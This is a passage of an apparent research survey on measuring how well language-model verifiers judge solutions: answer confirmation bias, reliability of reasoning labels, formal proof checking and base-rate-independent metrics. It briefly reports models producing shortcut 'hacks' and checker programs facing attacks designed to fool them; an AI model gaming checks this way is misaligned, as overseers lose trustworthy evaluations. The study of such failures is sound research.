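*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but a false step, according to labels that combined the judgements of physicists and language models. Eight verifiers of very different ability then judged whether each solution contained an error, first without being given the true answer and then with it, marked as known to be correct. The prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

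The table gives the average share of solutions in which the verifiers reported an error. The figures for the last two groups are calculated from the study's published averages.

| Solutions | Number | Without the answer | With the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no error | 130 | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Correct answer, false step | 24 | about 52% | about 44% |
| Wrong answer | 83 | about 65% | about 95% |

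Reasoning-scored balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%, but nearly all of the gain came from checking answers rather than reasoning. The verifiers caught 29.9 points more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers. For errors in solutions with correct answers, the change was −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0), which shows no sign of improvement but is too uncertain to establish a decline. Balanced accuracy among solutions with correct answers rose only from 58.6% to 59.7%.

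A program that only compared each solution's answer with the true one would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on this dataset, higher than the average verifier's. But it would miss all 24 solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

When verifiers learned the answer after giving a first verdict, they reported errors in 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but in only 18.0% of those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

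### Telling the verifier a false answer

Wrong-answer and flawed-correct solutions may contain different kinds of mistakes, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of the answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the verifiers, keeping the solutions the same and changing only the answer in the prompt.

Verifiers checked 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that each solution's own answer was the known correct one. Their rate of reporting errors was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a verifier had identified the exact false step without seeing any answer. Verifiers passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false answer that matched the solution.

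The researchers also did the reverse with 50 clean solutions. For each one, they took a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question and presented it as the known correct answer. Reports of errors rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly rejected cases, the verifier blamed a step in the middle of the solution, even though the reference labels marked no step as wrong.

This is stronger evidence than the patching experiment that the answer affects how models judge the reasoning, because the solutions did not change. More capable verifiers were also affected. Claude Fable 5 found errors in 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when given no answer, but in only 19.2% when given the matching false answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

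Yeadon and colleagues point out that this behaviour may be rational, because a solution that reaches an answer known to be correct is less likely to contain an error. But answer keys can be wrong. The researchers closely examined 99 reference answers and judged 16 of them to be incorrect or physically defective.

In ordinary self-verification, the model isn't given the correct answer, but it can still work out its own. If that matches the answer it is judging, the match may have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, since nothing confirms that its own answer is right. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the true answer but described it as unverified, balanced accuracy rose to 71.2%, about half the improvement they saw when they certified it as correct.

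### Natural errors without a known answer

The results without an answer are closest to how people would use a verifier in practice. On average, the verifiers reported errors in about 52% of the flawed-correct solutions, compared with 65% of those with wrong answers and 34.5% of the clean ones. Their verdicts seem to respond to both the answer and the reasoning, though not strongly to either.

The 52% overstates how well the verifiers detect errors, because they would have made some of those reports even without an error. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrates this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support agent. He planted faults in the agent's work, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and asked a language model to judge the case from the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Some faults left the reply unchanged, so the model could not have detected them.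 It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often. Subtracting false alarms leaves the physics verifiers with an advantage of about 18 points on flawed-correct solutions.

When a verifier accepts about half of the solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, its accuracy is nearly the same whether its verdicts are scored against the answer key or against the soundness of the reasoning. For a verifier with the average rates in the physics study, the two accuracies would differ by less than half a percentage point. Precision scored against the answer key would still be misleading, because about 77% of the accepted solutions would have a correct answer but only 68% would also be free of errors.

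A larger set of natural errors comes from *ProcessBench*, which includes 521 solutions with correct answers but flawed steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used these solutions to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They measured how often each model found the earliest wrong step. Three of the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and differed in their training data.

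| Source of the training labels | MATH, flawed-correct | MATH, all flawed | Omni-MATH, flawed-correct | Omni-MATH, all flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of steps | 50.0% | 48.0% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Whether continuations reach the right answer | 9.6% | 18.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| The second method, filtered by a language model's judgement of steps | 68.1% | 68.0% | 56.0% | 55.2% |

The model trained only on the outcomes of continuations was much worse at finding errors in solutions with correct answers than at finding errors in general. This is expected, because its training labels can count a flawed step as right if later work corrects the error. The other two models did about as well on these solutions as on flawed solutions overall. The training sets also differed in size and in the problems they covered, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison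 suggests that answer confirmation bias is avoidable.

Sun and colleagues tested the third of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on VAIR. It rejected 93.8% of the wrong-answer controls but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions, and 49% of those with a missing step. On natural errors in MATH, the same model was no worse at judging flawed-correct solutions than others. The two tests use different scoring methods, but the contrast suggests that much of the model's VAIR gap comes from the kinds of flaws the researchers planted.

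Step checks can also miss naturally occurring flaws in other fields. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a language model flagged 15 steps within correct answers, and an expert found that 7 of them were real errors. Even with a separate arithmetic check, the model found only 36% of the flawed steps in those answers.

### How far the evidence carries over

The two main studies define flaws differently. Yeadon and colleagues look for false statements and do not count an omitted derivation as an error, so many VAIR solutions with a missing step would pass under their rule. Most of their 24 flawed-correct physics solutions contain an error that hardly matters to the argument. In eight, the solver made the error in an exploratory branch or repaired it. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect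 the requested result. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the solver had to determine whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute, but argued from the amplitude instead and happened to get the right direction.

A verifier that accepts a solution with a harmless slip may be making a reasonable judgement, so the 52% may understate how well verifiers recognise arguments that fail. They caught 87.5% of the errors in the two solutions without a valid argument, but two solutions are far too few to support a general claim. Planting flaws provides larger samples of incomplete arguments, but these flaws are unlike the mistakes that models usually make.

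Instructions can also change the result. Mohammadi showed one model every step of the agent's work but asked it to judge only the reply. The model flagged cases with faults that left the reply unchanged 69 percentage points more often than matching cases without faults. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, the difference was 100 points. These were simple faults in a scripted setting. VAIR and the physics study already asked for a step-by-step check, so better instructions are unlikely to solve the whole problem.

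The VAIR solutions came from existing datasets or from researchers' alterations, and the physics verifiers mostly judged other models' work. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on self-verification, although it concerns wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model rejected 75 of its 129 wrong answers but identified the actual error in only 19 of those 75. On competition mathematics, it rejected 117 of 173 and identified the error in 30. All 192 rejections would count as right if graded against an answer key, including the 143 in which the model's objection was invalid.

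## Whether labels for reasoning are reliable enough

Someone has to decide which solutions are sound before verdicts can be scored against the reasoning, and experts often disagree about that. This is the best objection to reasoning-scored metrics. Soundness is the right thing to measure, but the labels may be so noisy that scoring against an answer key is still a better way to evaluate verifiers.

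### How far readers agree

The physics study allows a direct comparison because Yeadon and colleagues labelled both the answer and the reasoning in each solution, using two independent methods. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a five-round debate. Before that, six people had tested the labelling rules on 18 other solutions.

| Question | Physicists and models agree | Pairs of people in the pilot agree |
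|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Which step is wrong first? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. He set the labels for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that have a correct answer but a false step. The labels are therefore least reliable for those 24, the group on which the two standards differ.

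Some disagreements arise because one reader missed an error. *When LLMs Help* (2026), a study of grading in a university proof course, found this was often why graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants differed. The two groups gave the same grade for solution quality in 86.67% of cases. A language model matched the graduate assistants in only 67.33% of cases, because it often graded real mistakes more harshly and marked down skipped steps that the course allowed.

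More careful reading can resolve some disagreements over labels, but disagreements over what counts as an error need a rule. In the physics pilot, the largest source of dispute was exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but that making a false claim along the way is. Ignoring false claims in work that was later abandoned or repaired would remove eight of the 24 solutions from the flawed-correct category.

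Two readers can often agree by chance. If each accepts 90% of solutions at random, they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people compared 400 short answers with reference answers and reached a kappa of 0.95. Experts grading graduate-level proofs for *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, reached kappas between 0.48 and 0.77, partly because they disagreed about where partial credit begins and ends.

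Graders can settle many disagreements by discussing them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the proofs on a scale of 0 to 7 and discussed any difference of more than one point. But the graders could also consult a model's judgement, so their labels are not fully independent of the kind of system that such labels are usually used to test.

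### When models supply the labels

Expert reading is expensive, so Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models to identify hacks, or shortcut solutions. The panel agreed with experts on 75.4% of a labelled sample. It found 63 of the 103 expert-confirmed hacks (61.2%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). Those error rates alone don't guarantee that the prevalence figures are lower bounds, as Ren and colleagues call them. If the true share of hacks is *p*, the panel would flag 0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) of all solutions, which is less than *p* only when *p* is above about 30%. The error rates also can't be the same for every model, because they imply that the panel would flag at least 17% of any model's solutions, and it flagged only 12.3% of Kimi-K3's.

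The sample partly explains this. Ren and colleagues deliberately filled it with solutions that an earlier, single-model detector had flagged, which probably inflates both the share of hacks found and the share of false alarms. In an appendix, they adjust for this by taking the share of hacks that experts found separately among flagged and unflagged solutions, and weighting each by how common that group is in the full data. For the three strongest models in the original set, this raises the estimated share of hacks from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The calculation uses the earlier detector, but it supports treating the figures for hard problems as lower bounds.

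These results treat the expert labels as correct, but each label came from one expert, who later reviewed it. Nobody measured how often a second expert would have agreed, so the panel's 75% could be close to the rate at which two experts would agree, or well below it.

Agreement between models is not a good substitute for agreement with experts. On a sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude had a kappa of 0.81 with each other, while the earlier detector had a kappa of 0.42 with the experts. Models can share a tendency to accept text that looks like a derivation. In one solution, the solver claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The detector accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

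The choice of auditor can also change the result substantially. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that rewrites a solution as a chain of steps and certifies it if other models accept them. Of 105 certified answers to science questions, 87.6% matched the answer key. Outside models then audited the chains without seeing the key. The main audit accepted 61.0–67.6% of them, depending on how the researchers combined the judgements. Pairs of open-weight auditors accepted about 89–94% of the same chains, but with kappas near zero, which means agreement was close to what chance would produce. No human checked any of the chains, and the auditors saw a shortened version that may have left out context, so the acceptance rates reflect the auditors at least as much as the proofs.

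### Errors that annotators missed

Human labels can also make a verifier look worse than it is. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2026, first released in November 2025), Huang, Tang and colleagues tested a method that rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops once it finds an error.

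A method this strict should produce many false alarms. IMO-GradingBench is a set of Olympiad solutions with human grades. Huang and colleagues looked at proofs in it that had full marks but that the verifier had rejected, and judged whether the verifier's objections were valid.

| Verifier | Cases reviewed | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Objection unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
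| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms from the three stronger models, the model had found a critical error that the graders missed. Such labelling errors can make measured recall much too low. With this method, GPT-5-mini accepted 85.0% of the proofs labelled correct. If about half of its rejections were justified, as in the reviewed cases, and every proof it accepted was sound, its true recall would be about 92%.

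The review is limited because Huang and colleagues were judging their own method and had the verifier's objection in front of them, which makes it easier to find fault with a proof. They also looked only at apparent false alarms, so they would not have found errors that both the graders and the verifier missed. Even so, the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B make it unlikely that they simply sided with every verifier. When a strong verifier disagrees with a human label, the disagreement is only weak evidence that the verifier is wrong, but it is much better evidence when the verifier is weak.

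### Answer keys err too

Reference answers contain errors, and so do the programs that compare a model's answers with them. Yeadon and colleagues found faults in 16 of 99 physics reference answers. They kept 79 questions and corrected the key for 14 of them. They dropped other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles, for which 10⁶ and 10⁷ are both standard choices, and a model that chose 10⁶ would have been marked wrong despite making no mistake. Ren and colleagues gave experts a sample that covered more subjects and sources, and about 3% of its questions were defective.

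Matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers rule-based programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35–58% of correct answers. Language models used in place of these programs can instead accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, whereas a rule-based program accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

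Many of these errors are trivial. The four programs in *Where the Verifier Fails* accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the original. For one program, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Most of these errors are easy to recognise and fix, unlike disputes over a proof.

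### What noise does to a perfect verifier

The agreement figures give a rough estimate of how often each kind of label is wrong. Suppose two readers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong at the same rate *e*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Agreement of 95.6% then implies an error rate of about 2%, and agreement of 79.3% implies about 12%. If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rates are higher.

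In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 answers are correct, and 420 of those are also sound. We score one perfect verifier, which accepts exactly the 600 correct answers, against labels from a matching program that wrongly rejects 10% of them. We score another perfect verifier, which accepts exactly the 420 sound solutions, against labels from a single reader who is wrong 12% of the time.

| Measured rate | Perfect on answers, noisy matching program | Perfect on reasoning, single noisy reader |
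|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Correct-answer recall | 100.0% | 84.2% |
| Error recall | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Correct precision | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.87 | 0.75 |

In the second column, only sound solutions count as correct. Both verifiers lose points even though neither made a mistake, and the one judged on reasoning loses more, so the objection is right to that extent.

However, random errors lower scores without favouring one verifier over another. A reader who is wrong 12% of the time multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2 × 0.12, or 0.76. In the earlier example, verifier S, which reads the argument, was 13.5 points more accurate on reasoning than verifier K, which only compares answers. With the noisy reader, S would still lead by about 10 points. An error-free answer key would put K ahead by 13.5 points, and more data would not change that, because the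 key labels answers, not reasoning. Noisy reasoning labels are therefore better for comparing how well verifiers judge reasoning.

This argument is weaker when readers' errors are not random. In the physics study, the people and models who assigned the labels had access to the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reach the correct answer. Labels with that bias would favour K.

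Flags for flawed reasoning are also less reliable when flaws are rare. Among 1,000 correct answers to easy problems, perhaps 35 have flawed reasoning. A reader who is wrong 12% of the time would flag about 31 of them, along with about 116 sound solutions, so about one flag in five would be correct. An audit of correct answers therefore needs a second independent reading of each flagged solution, especially on easy problems.

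### What each standard can support

An answer key is good enough for scoring large numbers of verdicts, for training rewards and for choosing which answers to pass on. Researchers who use one should name the matching program and its settings, and check a sample of the rejected answers by hand. Even a perfectly accurate key can't show that a verifier recognises sound arguments.

Labels for whether a solution contains an error can show that one verifier is better than another when the difference between them is large. Ranking verifiers that are only a few points apart requires several readers to label many solutions and settle their disagreements. Labels for which step contains the error are even less reliable. If two careful readers choose the same step only half the time, a verifier that matches one reader half the time may be as good as the other reader. Without the reference answer, the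 physics verifiers identified the labelled step in an average of 26.1% of flawed solutions. The average rose to 38.2% for the 19 flawed solutions where both sets of labels and the final ruling agreed.

Researchers can also combine the standards. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first check the final answer against a key, then ask a language model whether every step follows. The key removes most of the wrong solutions, which makes the model's task easier. The researchers compared this filter's verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions and resolved the disagreements by hand. They found that the filter was right 93.5% of the time, though that figure leaves out any errors the filter and GPT-5.4 share.

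### What formal proof checking settles

Formal proof checking removes most of the disagreement about validity. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that computers can check, a small program called the kernel confirms that a proof establishes its statement. Software around the kernel can still fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let at least three proofs from one model appear to succeed even though the kernel had not properly verified them.

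The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one that people intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five sets of Lean problems in their various versions. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, though these counts can include the same problem in several versions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. In one combinatorics problem, a faulty condition made the assumptions contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a valid proof of that statement doesn't establish anything about the original problem.

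Automatic tests catch only some of these faults. The tests in *ProofPatch* (2026) are right about 96% of the statements they flag on their strict setting, but they find only 5–8% of unfaithful statements. The ones they miss are consistent but about the wrong thing, so a reader can detect them only by comparing them with the original text. Another common test is to translate a formal statement back into ordinary language, but *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that passed this test despite having contradictory assumptions.

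The same problem arises in research mathematics. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the mathematicians formalised results from the literature as well as their own. To test the formal statements for contradictions, they had an AI agent spend hours trying to prove something implausibly strong from them. They also checked the main statements themselves.

Formal checking is a reliable standard for verdicts on formal proofs, provided someone has checked that the formal statement matches the original problem. For verdicts on ordinary written solutions, someone must also translate the argument step by step into a formal proof, and a translator who fills a gap in the argument will turn a flawed solution into a valid proof.

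## Which rates to report when solver accuracy varies

Even with a flawless reference standard, accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on solver accuracy, which is the base rate of the table. A verifier can therefore score better on one solver's answers than on another's without being any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The verifier that accepts everything

If a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 95% accurate and has an error recall of zero. The verifier in the first worked example accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table below holds those two rates fixed and varies only the solver's accuracy.

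| Solver accuracy | Accuracy if the verifier accepts everything | Accuracy of the example verifier | F1 if the verifier accepts everything | F1 of the example verifier | Correct precision of the example verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 90.5% | 18.2% | 66.7% | 51.4% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 93.0% | 75.0% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 99.4% |

With the strongest solver, the example verifier has lower accuracy and F1 than a verifier that accepts every answer. It is still useful because it cuts the share of wrong answers from 5% of the solver's output to about 0.6% of the answers it accepts. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it gives a rejected correct answer the same weight as a stopped error, and this solver gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

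Precision is also misleading, because a high value may mostly reflect a good solver. The same verifier has a precision of 51.4% with the weakest solver and 99.4% with the strongest.

*The Future of Facts* (2026), which tests how well models check factual statements, compares a verifier's accuracy with that of always giving the more likely verdict, a strategy that can score well without checking anything. If 10% of the statements are wrong, a verifier must exceed 90% accuracy to count as useful. The comparison is worth making but is too strict a test for filtering. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, the example verifier would fail the test even though it rejects 90% of the errors.

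Current models are often accurate enough for the problem to matter. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, an October 2026 study, eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were 84% accurate. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored less than four points lower.

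### Rates that do not depend on solver accuracy

One remedy is to report recall on correct answers and recall on wrong answers, or to combine the two into balanced accuracy or Youden's J. None of these measures depends on the base rate, because each recall is computed from only correct or only wrong answers.

The two recalls also let a reader calculate precision for a new solver. Dividing correct-answer recall by the false acceptance rate gives what medical researchers call the likelihood ratio, which is 9.5 for the example verifier. Multiplying the odds that an answer is correct by this ratio gives the odds after acceptance. A solver with 10% accuracy has odds of 1 to 9, which become 9.5 to 9, a precision of 51.4%. The calculation holds only if the verifier's recalls stay the same with the new solver.

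Researchers need to report recall on both valid and invalid solutions, because a verifier can raise the first by accepting more solutions and the second by accepting fewer. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that check the work of AI agents. On one type of task, GPT-5.6-sol's programs accepted none of the attacks designed to fool them, but they accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions. Over all tasks, the models' programs rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid solutions and accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. Reporting only the first range would make the programs look much better than they are.

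### Sensitivity and leniency

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge says yes. Applied to verdicts, it assumes that the verifier gives each answer an internal score for how likely it is to be correct, and accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold. Correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and leniency depends on where the threshold is set.

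If the impressions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, both quantities can be calculated from the recalls:

d′ = z(correct-answer recall) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct-answer recall) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime") is the sensitivity, and c is the threshold, which is negative for a lenient verifier. For the example verifier, d′ is 1.64 + 1.28, or 2.93, and c is −0.18. The table compares it with two invented verifiers that have the same sensitivity but different thresholds. Solver accuracy is 60% throughout.

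| Verifier | c | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Correct precision | Average attempts until the verifier accepts one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.00 | 67.8% | 0.7% | 0.67 | 99.3% | 2.4 |
| Example | −0.18 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 0.85 | 93.4% | 1.6 |
| Lenient | −1.00 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 0.67 | 82.2% | 1.4 |

J doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on how lenient the verifier is. The example verifier has a higher J than the other two only because its threshold is closer to the middle. The strict and lenient verifiers have the same J, even though the strict one accepts almost no wrong answers and the lenient one accepts nearly a third of them.

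If the verifier gives a graded confidence instead of a binary verdict, researchers can evaluate it without choosing a threshold. They plot correct-answer recall against the false acceptance rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. All three verifiers in the table would have an area of 0.98. A binary verdict gives only one point on the curve, and joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area equal to balanced accuracy, so there is no reason to report both.

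Prompts can shift the threshold. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the prompt described one of the two replies as high-risk, the models usually became more reluctant to give it. On all three tasks, GPT-5's threshold c was below −0.6 when one reply was high-risk and above 0.6 when the other was. Its sensitivity sometimes changed too, by up to 41%.

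*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that with one strict prompt, most models missed almost no errors. The paper acknowledges that the models may have called most proofs incorrect, since its datasets don't mark where the errors are. Its comparison of small and frontier models is more informative. The small models' rate of missed errors was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. Greater leniency would also have lowered their false alarm rate, so the small models appear to be worse at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones.

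Reporting the correlation between verdicts and correctness does not solve the problem, because the correlation also depends on solver accuracy. For the example verifier, it falls from 0.85 to 0.64 when solver accuracy rises from 60% to 95%. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and used the Matthews correlation to measure how well that choice matched whether they could answer it. The best score was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect self-knowledge. The paper treats this score as unaffected by a model's general willingness to answer, but *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that the same statistic, there called phi, does depend on it.

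### What meta-d′ adds

Research on human confidence has dealt with the fact that people who are better at a task tend to be better at telling which of their answers are right. Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice task gets half the answers right by luck and can't know which half. The area under the ROC curve for confidence therefore rises with skill, even if the person's ability to use the available evidence stays the same.

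Meta-d′ corrects for this. In a typical experiment, a person chooses between two options and then rates their confidence. The choices give an ordinary d′ for the task. For an ideal observer, who bases confidence on exactly the evidence behind the choice, this d′ and the threshold for the choice determine the whole confidence curve. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the observed ratings to meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. As Fleming and Lau explain, dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means the confidence ratings reflect only 70% of the evidence available for the choice. The ratio can exceed 1 if the person gains further information before rating their confidence.

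*Skill and self-knowledge* uses this approach to separate insight from skill in the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves. Servajean and Servajean applied it to language models and found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a larger area under the curve than Mistral, but Mistral had the higher ratio. DeepSeek was judging the tone of sentences, while Mistral was telling spoken sentences from written ones. DeepSeek's area was larger because the model performed better on its task, not because it used the evidence better.

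Most self-verification studies can't use meta-d′, because it requires a choice between two options. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that open-ended questions don't offer one. If researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is near 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of Cacioli's study contained this mistake.

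Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness a model's confidence removes. On trivia questions, this ranged from 15.1% for Gemma 2 9B, the most accurate of four small models, to 30.0% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, the least accurate. More accurate models therefore don't necessarily have more informative confidence, but the exact relationship is uncertain. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the measure ranked the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. That pattern disappeared after Cacioli corrected a matching program that had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The measure still varies somewhat with the base rate, since the example verifier's verdicts remove 62% of the uncertainty when the solver is right 60% of the time and 52% when it is right 95% of the time.

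d′ is only a rough guide for verdicts because it assumes that confidence varies equally for correct and wrong answers. Cacioli's results violate that assumption, since confidence in correct answers was more variable than confidence in wrong ones for some models and less variable for others. A researcher can't test the assumption with a single pair of recalls.

### What a verdict is worth in use

Rates that ignore the base rate describe the verifier, but an operator wants to know how much the verdicts will improve the answers. Verifier gain, which is correct precision minus solver accuracy, measures this. Let *a* be solver accuracy, *t* correct-answer recall, *w* the false acceptance rate and *A* the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. Then:

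gain = *at*/*A* − *a* = *a*(*t* − *A*)/*A*

Because *A* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*w*, the difference *t* − *A* equals (1 − *a*)(*t* − *w*), and *t* − *w* is J. Therefore:

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)J/*A*

If the solver is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts at least some answers, every factor in the gain other than J is positive, so the gain has the same sign as J. At any base rate, the accepted answers are only as accurate as the answers as a whole when J is zero, and less accurate when J is negative.

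The gain depends heavily on the solver's accuracy. The example verifier adds 41.4 points when the solver is right 10% of the time, 33.4 points at 60% and 4.4 points at 95%. Its gain is greatest, at 51 points, when solver accuracy is about 24%. A small gain can therefore mean that the verifier is poor or that the solver leaves little to improve. Under the same formula, the strict verifier adds 39.3 points and the lenient one 22.2, despite having the same J, because the strict one accepts fewer answers. It therefore also needs more attempts.

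Lu and colleagues compared the improvement predicted by the gain with the improvement observed in actual rejection sampling, and the two correlated more strongly with ten attempts than with three. They tested twelve models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. If the verifier rejected every attempt, they kept the last one.

The verifier accepts fewer answers when the solver is less accurate, so the operator needs more attempts to get the same share of the full gain. If all problems are equally hard and the acceptance rate is *A*, that share is 1 − (1 − *A*)^(*k* − 1) after *k* attempts. With a solver accuracy of 60%, the operator gets 85% of the example verifier's full gain within three attempts. With a solver accuracy of 10%, the operator gets only 34% within three attempts and 84% within ten.

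Correlation shows that the gain ranks pairs of solvers and verifiers well, but it doesn't show that the predicted size is right. The formula overstates the improvement when problems differ in difficulty, as real ones do. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the other half. Over all answers, solver accuracy is 50% and the example verifier's precision is 90.5%, which predicts a gain of 40.5 points. But rejection sampling has to return one answer to every problem. Even with unlimited attempts, 98.8% of the final answers to the easy problems would be correct and 51.4% of those to the hard ones. The average is 75.1%, a gain of 25.1 points. The pooled figure is right for an operator who answers each question once and discards the rejected answers. For rejection sampling, it is better to calculate precision problem by problem, as Zhou and colleagues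 do.

Verdicts have another use, which is to estimate how often a solver is right, and their value for that purpose follows a different formula. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares two ways of spending human effort: checking a sample of the solver's answers directly, or checking enough verdicts to correct for the verifier's errors. If verdicts themselves cost nothing, the number of human labels needed for direct checking, divided by the number needed to calibrate the verifier, is:

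*a*(1 − *a*)J² / [*a*√(*t*(1 − *t*)) + (1 − *a*)√(*w*(1 − *w*))]²

For the example verifier, the ratio is 2.8 at a solver accuracy of 60%, so the verdicts save labels. At 10% and 95% the ratio is below 1, and checking answers directly takes fewer labels. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of current models had a ratio above 1 on the text questions. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 was 0.25, even though 84% of its verdicts were right. These two figures and GPT-5.5's own accuracy imply that Sonnet 5 rejected fewer than half of GPT-5.5's wrong answers.

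### Why a verifier's recalls change with the solver

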